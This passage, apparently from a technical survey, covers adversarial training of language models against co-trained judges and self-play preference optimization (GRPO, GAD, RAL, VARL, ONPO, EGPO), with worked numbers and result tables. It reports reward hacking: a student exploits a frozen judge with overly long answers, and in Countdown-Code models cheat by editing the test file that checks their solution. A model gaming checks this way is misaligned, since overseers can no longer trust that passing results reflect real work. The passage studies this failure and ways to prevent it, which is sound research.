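GRPO can cancel part of this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 therefore give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0, and the generator takes full-sized steps even when the judge's scores barely differ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. Adam's own rescaling may partly restore the division's effect.

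Bounding the score limits the influence of extreme values. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's probability that an answer is a reference answer as the reward, rather than the unbounded raw score, for stability. If four answers have raw scores of 10, 1, 0 and −1, GRPO gives the second an advantage of −0.34, because the first raises the mean to 2.5. After the scores are converted to probabilities, the second answer's advantage is +0.39.

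Another common penalty keeps reward scores centred on zero by adding the square of the sum of the preferred and rejected answers' scores to the loss. Scores of 5 and −5 sum to zero and get no penalty, so it does not limit the gap that drives the generator. *BaseReward* (2025), which trained judges of text and images, tested the penalty and left it out of its default recipe.

### Policies are simpler than weights

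If two policies answer the same prompt, the first one's win rate is

Σ π₁(y) π₂(y′) P(y beats y′)

summed over all pairs of answers. This is linear in each policy when the other is fixed. In matching pennies, let the players choose heads with probabilities p and q. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the average payoff is exactly xy, except that both numbers must stay between −1 and 1.

Training changes weights, however. If player 1's only weight is the log-odds a of heads, then x = tanh(a/2), and the payoff is neither convex nor concave in a. The gradient also contains the factor 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but 0.02 at p = 0.99, so a policy that is almost certain changes slowly when the opponent adapts. In a real language model, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that a model may be unable to represent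 the best policy that a formula prescribes.

The table shows which results survive.

| Result | Exact steps on policies | Sampled steps on weights |
|---|---|---|
| An equilibrium exists | Yes, for a finite set of answers | Not guaranteed |
| The average approaches equilibrium | Yes, with suitable steps | No general guarantee |
| Extragradient and optimistic last iterates converge | Yes, with small enough steps | At best locally, up to sampling noise |
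| Eigenvalues of H decide local convergence | Yes, if every answer keeps some probability | Yes for the average update, if it is smooth |
| Two learning rates lead to a Stackelberg solution | Only if the follower has a stable best response | Only under the same strong assumptions as for GANs |

The average in the second row is over policies, so using it means picking a saved model at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights gives a different policy, which doesn't have the same guarantee.

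### Starting from a pretrained model

Early text GANs had little pretraining to build on. In 2017, Yu and colleagues introduced SeqGAN, which trained a small recurrent network by policy gradient against a discriminator. The discriminator scored only complete texts, so the method completed each partial text several times and averaged the scores to get a reward for each token. The network also needed ordinary next-word training first.

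Caccia and colleagues' *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) compared text GANs with ordinary language models at many sampling temperatures. A lower temperature makes likely words more likely, which improves quality but reduces variety. Ordinary training gave a better trade-off, was easier and took less computation, so the GANs' apparent gains in quality had come with a loss of variety.

TextGAIL (2020) started from pretrained networks and reported better quality and variety than ordinary training. Bou and colleagues consider it structurally similar to their own method but note that it also trained the generator directly on human examples. Doing the same with today's reasoning models would require examples of the reasoning as well as the answers.

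Current players start much closer to fluent text. Chi and colleagues initialised the judge from the student's weights and trained both briefly before the adversarial stage. A good start makes local convergence theorems more relevant, but a fluent model can still be far from the equilibrium of its game.

Unlike most GAN generators, language models can compute the exact probability of any text they write, so a KL penalty can also keep them near a reference policy.

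The penalty can stop rotation as well as reward hacking. In matching pennies, with a reference that plays heads and tails equally often, β KL is approximately (β/2)x² near the equilibrium. If both players' losses include this term, the eigenvalues of H change from ±i to β ± i, and simultaneous steps converge when the step size h is below 2β/(1 + β²). With β = 0.001, the value Chi and colleagues used, that limit would be about 0.002 in this game, so a weak penalty adds very little damping. A strong penalty adds more, but it moves the point where training settles unless the reference is itself an equilibrium.

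A KL penalty also gives a player a unique best response in policy space. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this in a preference game where the follower sees the leader's answer before writing its own. The two-rate theorem requires a unique best response, but uniqueness in policy space does not guarantee that training the weights will find that response.

### Which remedies remain available

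| Remedy | What it needs | Available for text? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating steps, separate learning rates | Ordinary gradients | Yes |
| Optimistic or extragradient steps | A stored or second gradient | Yes, but with more noise or more sampling |
| Averaged weights | A copy of the weights | Yes |
| SGA | Mixed derivatives | In principle, but very noisy and apparently untested |
| Consensus optimization | Mixed derivatives and each player's own curvature | In principle; only a one-player relative has a test |
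| Advantage Alignment | Both players' advantages | Yes, for games where both can gain |
| R1 and R2 | The judge's gradient with respect to its input | Only on embeddings, with a weaker justification |
| Bounded scores, weight decay | Access to the judge's output or weights | Yes |
| KL penalty | Probabilities under a reference policy | Yes, and easier than for most GANs |
| Replay buffer | Stored samples | Yes |
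| Packing | A judge that reads several answers at once | Yes, but the answers then share one score |

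## Training a text generator together with its judge

A text generator trained together with its judge is the closest language-model counterpart to a GAN. The judge learns to tell the generator's answers from reference answers, which take the place of real images, and the generator learns to write answers that the judge scores higher. The reference answers can come from a stronger model, people or a file of correct solutions. This method suits tasks where good answers are easier to collect than to score by a fixed rule, such as writing grant proposals.

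### One round of training

Chi and colleagues call their version Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). It starts with a warm-up of one epoch, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers and the judge learns to score those answers above the student's. The judge is a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns the last token's hidden state into a single number. Each round then has five steps:

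1. Take a batch of prompts, each with the teacher's stored answer.
2. Let the student write eight answers to every prompt.
3. Score the eight answers with the judge.
4. Turn the scores into advantages with GRPO and update the student.
5. Pair the teacher's answer with each of the eight student answers and update the judge.

If t is the teacher's answer and y₁ to y₈ are the student's, the judge minimises the average over i of

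log(1 + e^(−(D(t) − D(yᵢ))))

The judge's loss has the same form as the relativistic pairing loss of image GANs. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and four student answers score 1, 0, 0 and −1, the judge's loss is 0.154 and the student's advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The teacher's score enters only the judge's loss.

### What the pairwise loss and the warm-up contribute

Chi and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o graded each student answer alongside a reference answer it had written itself, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The table shows results on held-out LMSYS prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7.

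| Qwen2.5 student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

These scores may slightly overstate GAD's quality. The smallest student's answers averaged 438 tokens with GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher and 318 after fine-tuning, and language models often give longer answers higher grades. Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths. But human raters also favoured GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons against the other two versions and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every case.

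The pairwise loss accounts for much of the gain. When Chi and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy, which classifies each answer separately, the smallest student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9, close to the 47.5 it reached with plain fine-tuning.

The warm-up matters just as much. Without a warm-up for the student, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.7 instead of 50.8, probably because the judge could tell the two sets of answers apart too easily. Without one for the judge, the model scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. An untrained judge's scores gave the student little to learn from. Chi and colleagues don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

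### Frozen and co-trained judges

The judge has to keep learning because a generator can exploit a fixed one. To test this, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one epoch, trained a judge on its answers for two epochs and then froze the judge. After about 300 more steps, the student was hacking the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This did not happen when the judge was trained alongside the student.

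A frozen judge can also destroy variety. Bou and colleagues asked a model with 8 billion parameters to write research abstracts. The prompt didn't name a field, but the reference abstracts were all biomedical. In one run, the reward came from a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the field and had to pick the real abstract from a pair of one real and one generated. The reward rose steadily, but by step 2,000, 125 of 128 generated abstracts described microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge of 14 billion parameters, nearly all abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

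Haiku was frozen, but it also had never trained on the task and gave only a yes-or-no verdict, whereas the co-trained judge gave a probability, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge. Still, the result shows that a capable judge with the right instructions isn't enough to prevent collapse.

Frozen judges are less dangerous when the model is also rewarded for correct answers. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with one reward for the correct final answer and another for sound reasoning. Their judge divided the reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens and gave each a yes or no. The table shows accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

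| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0 |
| Correct answer only | 56.3 |
| Correct answer and an untuned frozen judge | 56.7 |
| Correct answer and a frozen judge tuned for this task | 58.6 |
| Correct answer and a co-trained judge | 61.3 |

The frozen judge helped here, and training did not collapse in 400 steps. Co-training added 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on this test, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three training runs with ten samples each. Their judge also earned a reward when its verdicts matched whether the final answer was correct, so it could not drift as freely as a judge that only learns to spot generated text. Without that reward, accuracy was 60.2.

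A co-trained judge can undo an exploit that has already started. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used Countdown-Code, a task in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target and write the solution into a Python file. The model can cheat by editing the file that tests the solution. When the test was the only reward, the model soon cheated almost every time. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the test result by the judge's probability that the answer is a demonstration, and uses the product as the reward. With VARL, cheating rose at around step 30 and then fell back almost to zero, probably because the judge had learned that edited test files were a sign of generated answers.

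A KL penalty did not prevent cheating. At all three strengths that Damani and colleagues tried, including zero, more than 96 per cent of answers involved cheating, compared with 1 per cent under VARL. They suggest that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so a token-by-token penalty differs little between the two. However, the judge's success depends on the demonstrations. Here 10 per cent of them involved cheating, and a larger share would have made it harder for the judge to recognise cheating answers as generated.

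### Replaying old answers

A judge that trains only on the latest answers can lose the ability to recognise earlier ones, as in image GANs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a replay buffer to GAD. Half of each judge batch comes from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which cover about 16 updates. Each stored comparison keeps its prompt and the teacher's answer. The student still learns only from new answers.

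They show how the pool changes the reward. For a given prompt, the best possible judge under the pairwise loss gives answer y the score

log(teacher's probability of y / negative probability of y) + constant

where the negative probability is how often y occurs among the generated answers in the judge's training data. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80 per cent of the time and the current student 20 per cent. Without a pool, the judge's scores for A and B differ by

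log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

If the pool contains A and B equally often, the mixture of new and old answers contains A 35 per cent of the time. The difference shrinks to

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

The judge still scores A higher, but its scores depend less on one snapshot of the student. With only two kinds of answer, GRPO would cancel this change, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without the pool. The pool affects GRPO only when there are at least three kinds of answer and the relative distances between their scores change.

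Old answers can also bias the judge. If the student now writes A 80 per cent of the time, like the teacher, the correct difference is zero. With the same pool as before, the difference is about 0.77, so the student would overshoot and write A too often. The error disappears once the pool has filled with the student's new answers, which favours a short memory. Ma and colleagues prove only that the pool makes rewards more accurate if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias.

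The game xy shows the same risk. With simultaneous steps and h = 0.1, the spiral widens by about 2 per cent per step, instead of half a per cent, if player 2 trains half on the current x and half on the x from ten steps earlier. Player 2 has a single parameter, so old values only delay its response. A judge with more capacity can use old answers to learn to recognise several kinds of answer at once. Replay therefore remedies forgetting but can make pure rotation worse.

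On balance, the pool helped in the experiments. Ma and colleagues trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters and had three other language models grade the answers on four sets of prompts. With the same amount of judge training, the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD when averaged over the four sets, depending on the student and the grader. All 24 individual comparisons favoured the pool, but they are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers. Each student also had only three pairs of runs.

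The judge's accuracy on new answers also varied less. Its standard deviation over training fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and accuracy dropped below chance once in 748 updates rather than six times. These figures come from a single pair of runs, and each judge faced a different student, so they reflect the student as well as the judge.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found a larger effect in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), trains a single model as both generator and judge. As the judge, it reasons in writing about which of two answers came from an expert. Its replay buffer stores all past answers. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.3 per cent with replay and 35.4 per cent without. Removing replay lowered the score more than removing any of the other four components tested.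 The margin of error, about 1.9 points, reflects the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs.

### Groups in which every answer scores alike

GRPO learns from differences between the scores of the student's answers, but the judge's loss rewards only the difference between teacher and student scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that these aims conflict, because for a given average student score, the judge's loss is lowest when all student answers score the same.

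In the earlier example, the teacher score was 2, the student scores were 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the judge's loss was 0.154. If the judge scores all four student answers 0, the loss falls to 0.127, but the student has no advantages to learn from. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 give almost the same low loss, and GRPO scales them up to the same advantages as the original scores. When the scores are this close, tiny errors in them determine which answers the student learns to prefer.

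Cui and colleagues measured how often this happens in a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student. In about 8.5 per cent of groups, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.15 times that of all scores at the same step. This share hardly changed during training. In tests with a smaller model, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the problem only slightly.

Their remedy adds a small term to the judge's loss. This term sorts the eight scores and penalises their squared distance from eight values spaced like a sample from a normal distribution with the same mean. A second change raises the size of each standardised score to the power 1.5, which widens the larger differences before GRPO computes the advantages. Together, the two changes reduced the share of flat groups to below 2 per cent, and every remaining flat group consisted of eight identical answers. They added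 about 0.1 per cent to training time.

The student's score rose from 48.44 with GAD to 50.19 with both changes. With the new judge term alone, the score fell to 47.52 after one adversarial epoch but reached 49.60 after two. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama student, GAD without these changes scored 42.57, below the 43.04 of plain fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found that GAD beat fine-tuning by only 0.1 to 1.9 points with their Qwen student, depending on the grader. Adversarial training with a pairwise judge therefore doesn't reliably beat fine-tuning without other changes.

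The calibration term has a potential drawback near equilibrium, like that of WGAN-GP in image GANs. When the student's distribution matches the teacher's, the ideal judge gives every answer the same score, but the term still pushes the scores apart. This matters little while the student is clearly behind the teacher. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the judge was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at equilibrium.

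RARO, by Cai and colleagues, addresses the same problem by letting the judge declare a tie. If the generator and expert are equally good, a judge that must choose between them can only guess, and GRPO would turn the random wins and losses into full-sized updates. In the DeepMath setting, the judge receives 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so its best option is to declare a tie unless its choice is more than 55 per cent likely to be correct. The generator receives 0.6 for every tie. If all its answers tie, their rewards are equal and GRPO leaves the generator unchanged. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent.

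### Training without a verifier

Where a program can check answers, its verdict provides a verifiable reward, which is the natural standard for a learned judge. RARO falls short of this standard on DeepMath, where its 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for training with verifiable rewards.

Bou and colleagues came closer with Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Their judge is a separate language model that reads one answer at a time, without the generator's reasoning, and outputs a single token for "reference" or "generated". The generator's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to "reference", and answers in the wrong format get no reward. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems, except for Countdown-Code, where it shows the average reward.

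| Task and generator | Verifiable reward | RAL, judge as large as the generator | RAL, larger judge | Fine-tuning on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.449 |
| Finding a molecule's formula from its structure, 8 billion | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.945 |

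On the first two tasks, there was no statistically significant difference between RAL with a larger judge and training with verifiable rewards, though RAL trained for longer. On the chemistry task, RAL was clearly better than verifiable rewards, possibly because a yes-or-no reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all eight answers are wrong, while the judge can still rank them. However, plain fine-tuning was better than both, so this task didn't need adversarial training.

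The judge's prompt for multiplication stated that references were exact products, and its prompt for Countdown-Code listed the rules for a valid solution. The experiments therefore show that a judge can learn to apply a stated rule without feedback from a verifier, but they are weaker evidence that it can discover the rule from examples.

The last experiment had no verifier. A generator with 32 billion parameters learned to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles, training against a judge with 235 billion. Graders saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. Five other language models chose wrongly 35 per cent of the time on average when the generator was trained with RAL, compared with at most 4 per cent for the untrained generator, a fine-tuned one or leading commercial models. Human experts chose wrongly 55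 per cent of the time for RAL and 44 per cent for the untrained generator. So the experts could no longer tell the abstracts apart, but the language models still could.

### How RAL keeps the two players together

Bou and colleagues used four measures to stabilise training:

- An update gate skips the judge's update while its running accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75 per cent. After at most 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway.
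- A replay buffer supplied a third of each judge batch in the grant experiment. It covered the last 500 generator batches, a much longer memory than the 16 updates of Ma and colleagues.
- An averaged copy of the judge computed the rewards in the grant experiment. At each update it kept 99.5 per cent of its old weights, so it averaged over roughly 200 updates.
- The reward was the judge's probability instead of its raw score.

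According to GAN theory, the discriminator should learn faster than the generator, and Bou and colleagues gave the judge a learning rate 1.5 to 10 times as high as the generator's. The gate keeps the judge from getting so far ahead that the generator has no chance of fooling it.

Image GANs keep their averaged generators outside the training loop, but here the generator trains against the averaged judge. Changes in the judge therefore reach the generator with a delay. In the game xy, such a delay makes the players spiral outwards faster. Averaging may still help with a large judge whose scores jump from one update to the next, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

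Damani and colleagues explain why the probability is a safer reward than its logarithm in VARL. Suppose an answer passes the test and the judge assigns it a probability of 0.2. If the reward is the logarithm, this answer gets about −1.6 while an answer that fails the test gets 0, so GRPO would train the model to produce failing answers. If the reward is the probability itself, the passing answer gets 0.2 and the failing answer gets 0.

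Even with all four measures, the generator's reward and the judge's accuracy kept rising and falling in a sawtooth pattern. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high, so forgetting can't explain the swings. They are consistent with the generator repeatedly finding new features that fool the judge for a while, unlike the cycles of xy, where the players return to old positions. The share of graders fooled by the abstracts also dropped at times before recovering, so the final model's quality depends partly on when training stops.

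### Choosing what the judge reads

A judge may learn to recognise references by features that have nothing to do with quality. Damani and colleagues saw this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories. Given the full stories, the judge relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. They then had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the judge only these summaries. Training became steadier, and the stories did better in comparisons with human ones. This is one of the few cases in which researchers traced oscillation in a language model to a particular feature.

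The co-trained judge also made VARL's stories more varied and closer to the human ones. When the reward came only from comparisons with human stories, more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of the human ones. The co-trained judge can penalise this overuse even though it reads one story at a time, because an ominous tone becomes evidence that a story is generated. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent.

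Chi and colleagues got a different result in a toy experiment where the teacher's distribution had several peaks but the student could represent only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's distribution across all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those the student could reach. Co-training can therefore preserve variety when the generator can match the references, but may lose some when it cannot.

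### Which stabilisers researchers have tested

The table shows which measures researchers compared directly with an alternative and which they used without such a comparison. Even a direct comparison covers only the models and tasks in that study.

| Measure | Direct comparison | Used without one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that compares answers in pairs | Chi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues | Ma and colleagues, Cui and colleagues |
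| Generator warm-up | Chi and colleagues | Ma and colleagues, Cui and colleagues |
| Judge warm-up | Chi and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| Co-trained instead of frozen judge | Chi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Damani and colleagues |
| Replay | Ma and colleagues, Cai and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
| Tie verdict | Cai and colleagues | None |
| Calibrated scores | Cui and colleagues | None |
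| Summaries as the judge's input | Damani and colleagues | None |
| Update gate | None | Bou and colleagues |
| Averaged judge | None | Bou and colleagues |
| Bounded reward | Theoretical argument by Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |

The evidence for a pairwise judge is less uniform than the table suggests. It beat a single-answer judge in both direct comparisons, by 1.0 point in GAD and by 4.4 in RARO. But RAL has the best results compared with verifiable rewards, and its judge evaluates one answer at a time. RAL also used larger judges and bounded rewards, so it is not clear whether a pairwise judge would have improved its results.

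### Whether a stronger judge helps

Results differ on whether a larger judge helps. In RAL, larger judges gave better results on all three tasks with a verifier, and on Countdown-Code the smaller ones stopped improving or got worse. In GAD, replacing a judge of 3 billion parameters with one of 7 billion lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.5 with a judge of 14 billion and 50.8 with one its own size. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two players should be balanced. Liu and colleagues got good results from a judge about a fifth the size of the generator, but their generator also had a reward for correct answers.

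The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In arithmetic, the only reliable difference between a reference answer and a generated one is whether the generated one is correct, so a more capable judge has to get better at checking correctness. Chat answers also differ in style and length, and a larger judge may get better at spotting those differences instead. RAL also limited its judge with a gate and a bounded reward, while GAD used raw scores and updated the judge at every step.

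In image GANs, a discriminator that wins too easily can leave the generator with almost no gradient. A text generator trained with GRPO can still learn from such a judge, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, as long as the judge ranks the rejected answers in a useful order. This fails when the judge gives only a verdict, as in RARO, because a judge that picks the expert every time gives all the generator's answers the same reward of zero.

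A larger judge also need not be a less constrained one. Small discriminators made image GANs miss modes, and large ones worked well when gradient penalties limited their slope. RAL combines a large judge with a gate and a bounded reward, which is consistent with these results, although no study has varied the judge's size with and without these limits.

For a new task, it is therefore worth checking how well the judge ranks answers before moving to a larger one. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges' scores tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely. The same test needs only a small set of answers of known quality. If a larger judge separates references from generated answers more accurately but ranks the generated ones no better, it is probably using the extra capacity to recognise style.

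## Self-play between equal opponents

Equal opponents have no fixed target, unlike a generator that trains against a judge and has reference answers to aim for, because each opponent's reward depends on how the other currently plays. The simplest contest of this kind between language models is a preference game, in which a preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first policy's answer to the second's. The first policy's payoff is that probability, and the second's is one minus that probability. In practice, a single network usually plays both sides.

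### Why plain self-play circles

An ordinary reward model gives every answer a score, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. A group's preferences can break this rule. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

To simplify the arithmetic, let A always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A. The only equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Let w_t(y) be the win rate of answer y against the current policy π_t. Plain self-play maximises the win rate against π_t, minus a charge for moving away from π_t, and the result is

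log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η w_t(y) + constant

where η is the learning rate. If the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.625, so C becomes more common. This helps B, which beats C, and the spread of B then helps A.

With infinitely small steps, the product of the three probabilities never changes, and the policy follows a closed loop. With any fixed step size, the policy spirals outward. Near the equilibrium with η = 0.5, a full turn takes about 44 steps, and the distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-probabilities, grows by 1.0 per cent per step. This rotation occurs even though only one policy is training, so sharing a network between the two players doesn't prevent it.

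### A KL penalty as damping

A KL penalty of strength β on both players can damp this rotation, as it does in matching pennies. The update becomes

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η w_t(y) + constant

Each step now pulls the log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way towards the reference. If the reference gives the three answers equally often, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance by

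(1 − ηβ)² + η²/12

The policy therefore converges locally if η < 2β/(β² + 1/12). This limit is about 2.1 for β = 0.1 and 0.24 for β = 0.01.

The penalty for moving away from the previous policy is also a KL term, but it only sets the step size. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train image models with both penalties, using the previous-policy penalty for stability and the reference penalty to protect against reward hacking. In the three-answer cycle, the previous-policy penalty only slows the outward spiral, whereas the reference penalty can reverse it.

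The resulting shift in the equilibrium can be large. With β = 0.1 and a reference that gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, the equilibrium of the penalised game is about 39 per cent A, 19 per cent B and 42 per cent C. An opponent that always answers C beats this policy 60 per cent of the time.

Munos and colleagues introduced the preference game to language-model training in 2023 with an algorithm, Nash-MD, that already included the penalty. Nash-MD mixes the current policy with the reference, in proportion to π_t^(1−ηβ) π_ref^(ηβ), and uses the mixture as both the opponent and the starting point of the next step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that computing this mixture exactly is infeasible for whole texts, so Nash-MD samples from an approximation.

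### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), leaves out the reference penalty and changes the update instead. It keeps a second policy π′ and predicts that the next win rates will equal the last ones:

log π_t = log π′_t + η w_{t−1} + constant
log π′_{t+1} = log π′_t + η w_t + constant

Eliminating π′ gives

log π_{t+1} = log π_t + 2η w_t − η w_{t−1} + constant

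ONPO applies the optimistic step from GAN training to log-probabilities. It fits both policies to the same batch of compared answers, so the second policy needs no extra preference labels.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) keep the penalty and take an extragradient step in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. They first update the policy to get a trial policy, then use win rates against that trial policy to compute the real update.

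The table shows the change in distance per step near the equilibrium of the three-answer cycle, with η = 0.5 and a reference that gives each answer equally often.

| Update | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | +1.0% | +0.5% | −3.9% |
| Nash-MD | +1.0% | +0.5% | −4.0% |
| ONPO | −1.1% | Not part of the method | Not part of the method |
| EGPO | −1.0% | −1.5% | −6.1% |

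Plain self-play already converges well with a strong penalty. The trial step matters most when the penalty is weak, which is also when the penalised equilibrium is closest to the original one.

### What the proofs guarantee

Both papers measure progress by the duality gap. In a preference game, this is the best possible opponent's win rate against a policy minus that opponent's loss rate. The gap is zero for an equilibrium policy and 0.2 for a policy that the best opponent beats 60 per cent of the time.

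Zhang and colleagues proved that ONPO's average policy over T rounds has a gap of at most 4√D/T in the original game, while their bound for plain self-play is 4√D/√T. Here D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. The theorem applies to the average policy, but the algorithm returns the last one. ONPO's bound is also weak for long texts. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, D is at least 1,082. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound is informative only after more than 130 rounds.

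Zhou and colleagues proved a stronger kind of result, because it covers the last policy. In the penalised game, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and EGPO's policy after T steps is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T × (initial divergence) + 4σ² log(3N)/β

where N is the number of possible answers and σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates. A weaker penalty therefore leaves the policy more exposed to noise. With exact win rates, a uniform reference and a small enough β, the last policy also approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

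Their theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), which is about 0.14 for three answers. For answers of only two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, N is 2.5 billion and the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.1, the first term would then take about 35 billion steps to halve. Such a small η may not be necessary in practice, since EGPO converges in the three-answer cycle at η = 0.5, but the theorem gives no usable learning rate for a language model.

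These proofs also treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for every answer, unlike a network with shared weights.

### Results on language models

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, the current policy wrote eight answers, and a preference model compared them in a tournament to find a winner and a loser. The baselines were iterative Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model, and two other self-play methods, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and INPO. SPPO uses the plain update without a reference penalty, and INPO adds the penalty.

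The table gives win rates in per cent on two sets of user requests, as judged by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
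| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

ONPO won three of the four comparisons with INPO, but it both adds an optimistic step and drops the reference penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to optimism alone. The theorem sets the learning rate η to at most ½, while Zhang and colleagues tested values from about 67 to 200. In the three-answer cycle, optimistic steps diverge once η exceeds 2. Training may have worked anyway because a network that only partly fits its target moves much less than the formula prescribes.

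The EGPO experiment has a closer control, the plain update on the same penalised game. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts, with a second Gemma model as the preference model. After ten epochs, EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for the plain update. It also won 56 to 58 per cent of direct comparisons with the plain update. However, each EGPO update uses two rounds of samples, and the same preference model guided the training and scored the results. The test therefore shows that EGPO optimised the preference model's preferences better, but not that people would prefer its answers.

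The implementation mattered more than the choice of update. Nash-MD reached 72.9 per cent when Zhou and colleagues rewrote it as a direct gradient step, but only 55.2 per cent with an existing policy-gradient implementation. They also found a mild inconsistency in the rankings, where a method called MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. This is not a cycle, because both methods beat the reference policy. Win rates alone cannot show whether training rotated.

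### Regularisation and noisy preferences

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reference penalty is unnecessary because each ONPO step already stays close to the previous policy. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) present evidence for a penalty. They extended SPPO training on Mistral-7B to nine rounds, and the model's corrected AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 29.2 per cent in the third. With two KL penalties combined, the win rate was 35.4 per cent after three rounds. They tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, which may account for part of the gap.

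Damping would explain this result, but so would protection against reward hacking, the explanation Tang and colleagues favour. Their preference model had only 0.4 billion parameters and could easily misjudge answers unlike those of the reference policy. With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the improvement was 0.44 points, which they describe as modest. If rotation were the main problem, a better preference model should not make the penalty much less useful.

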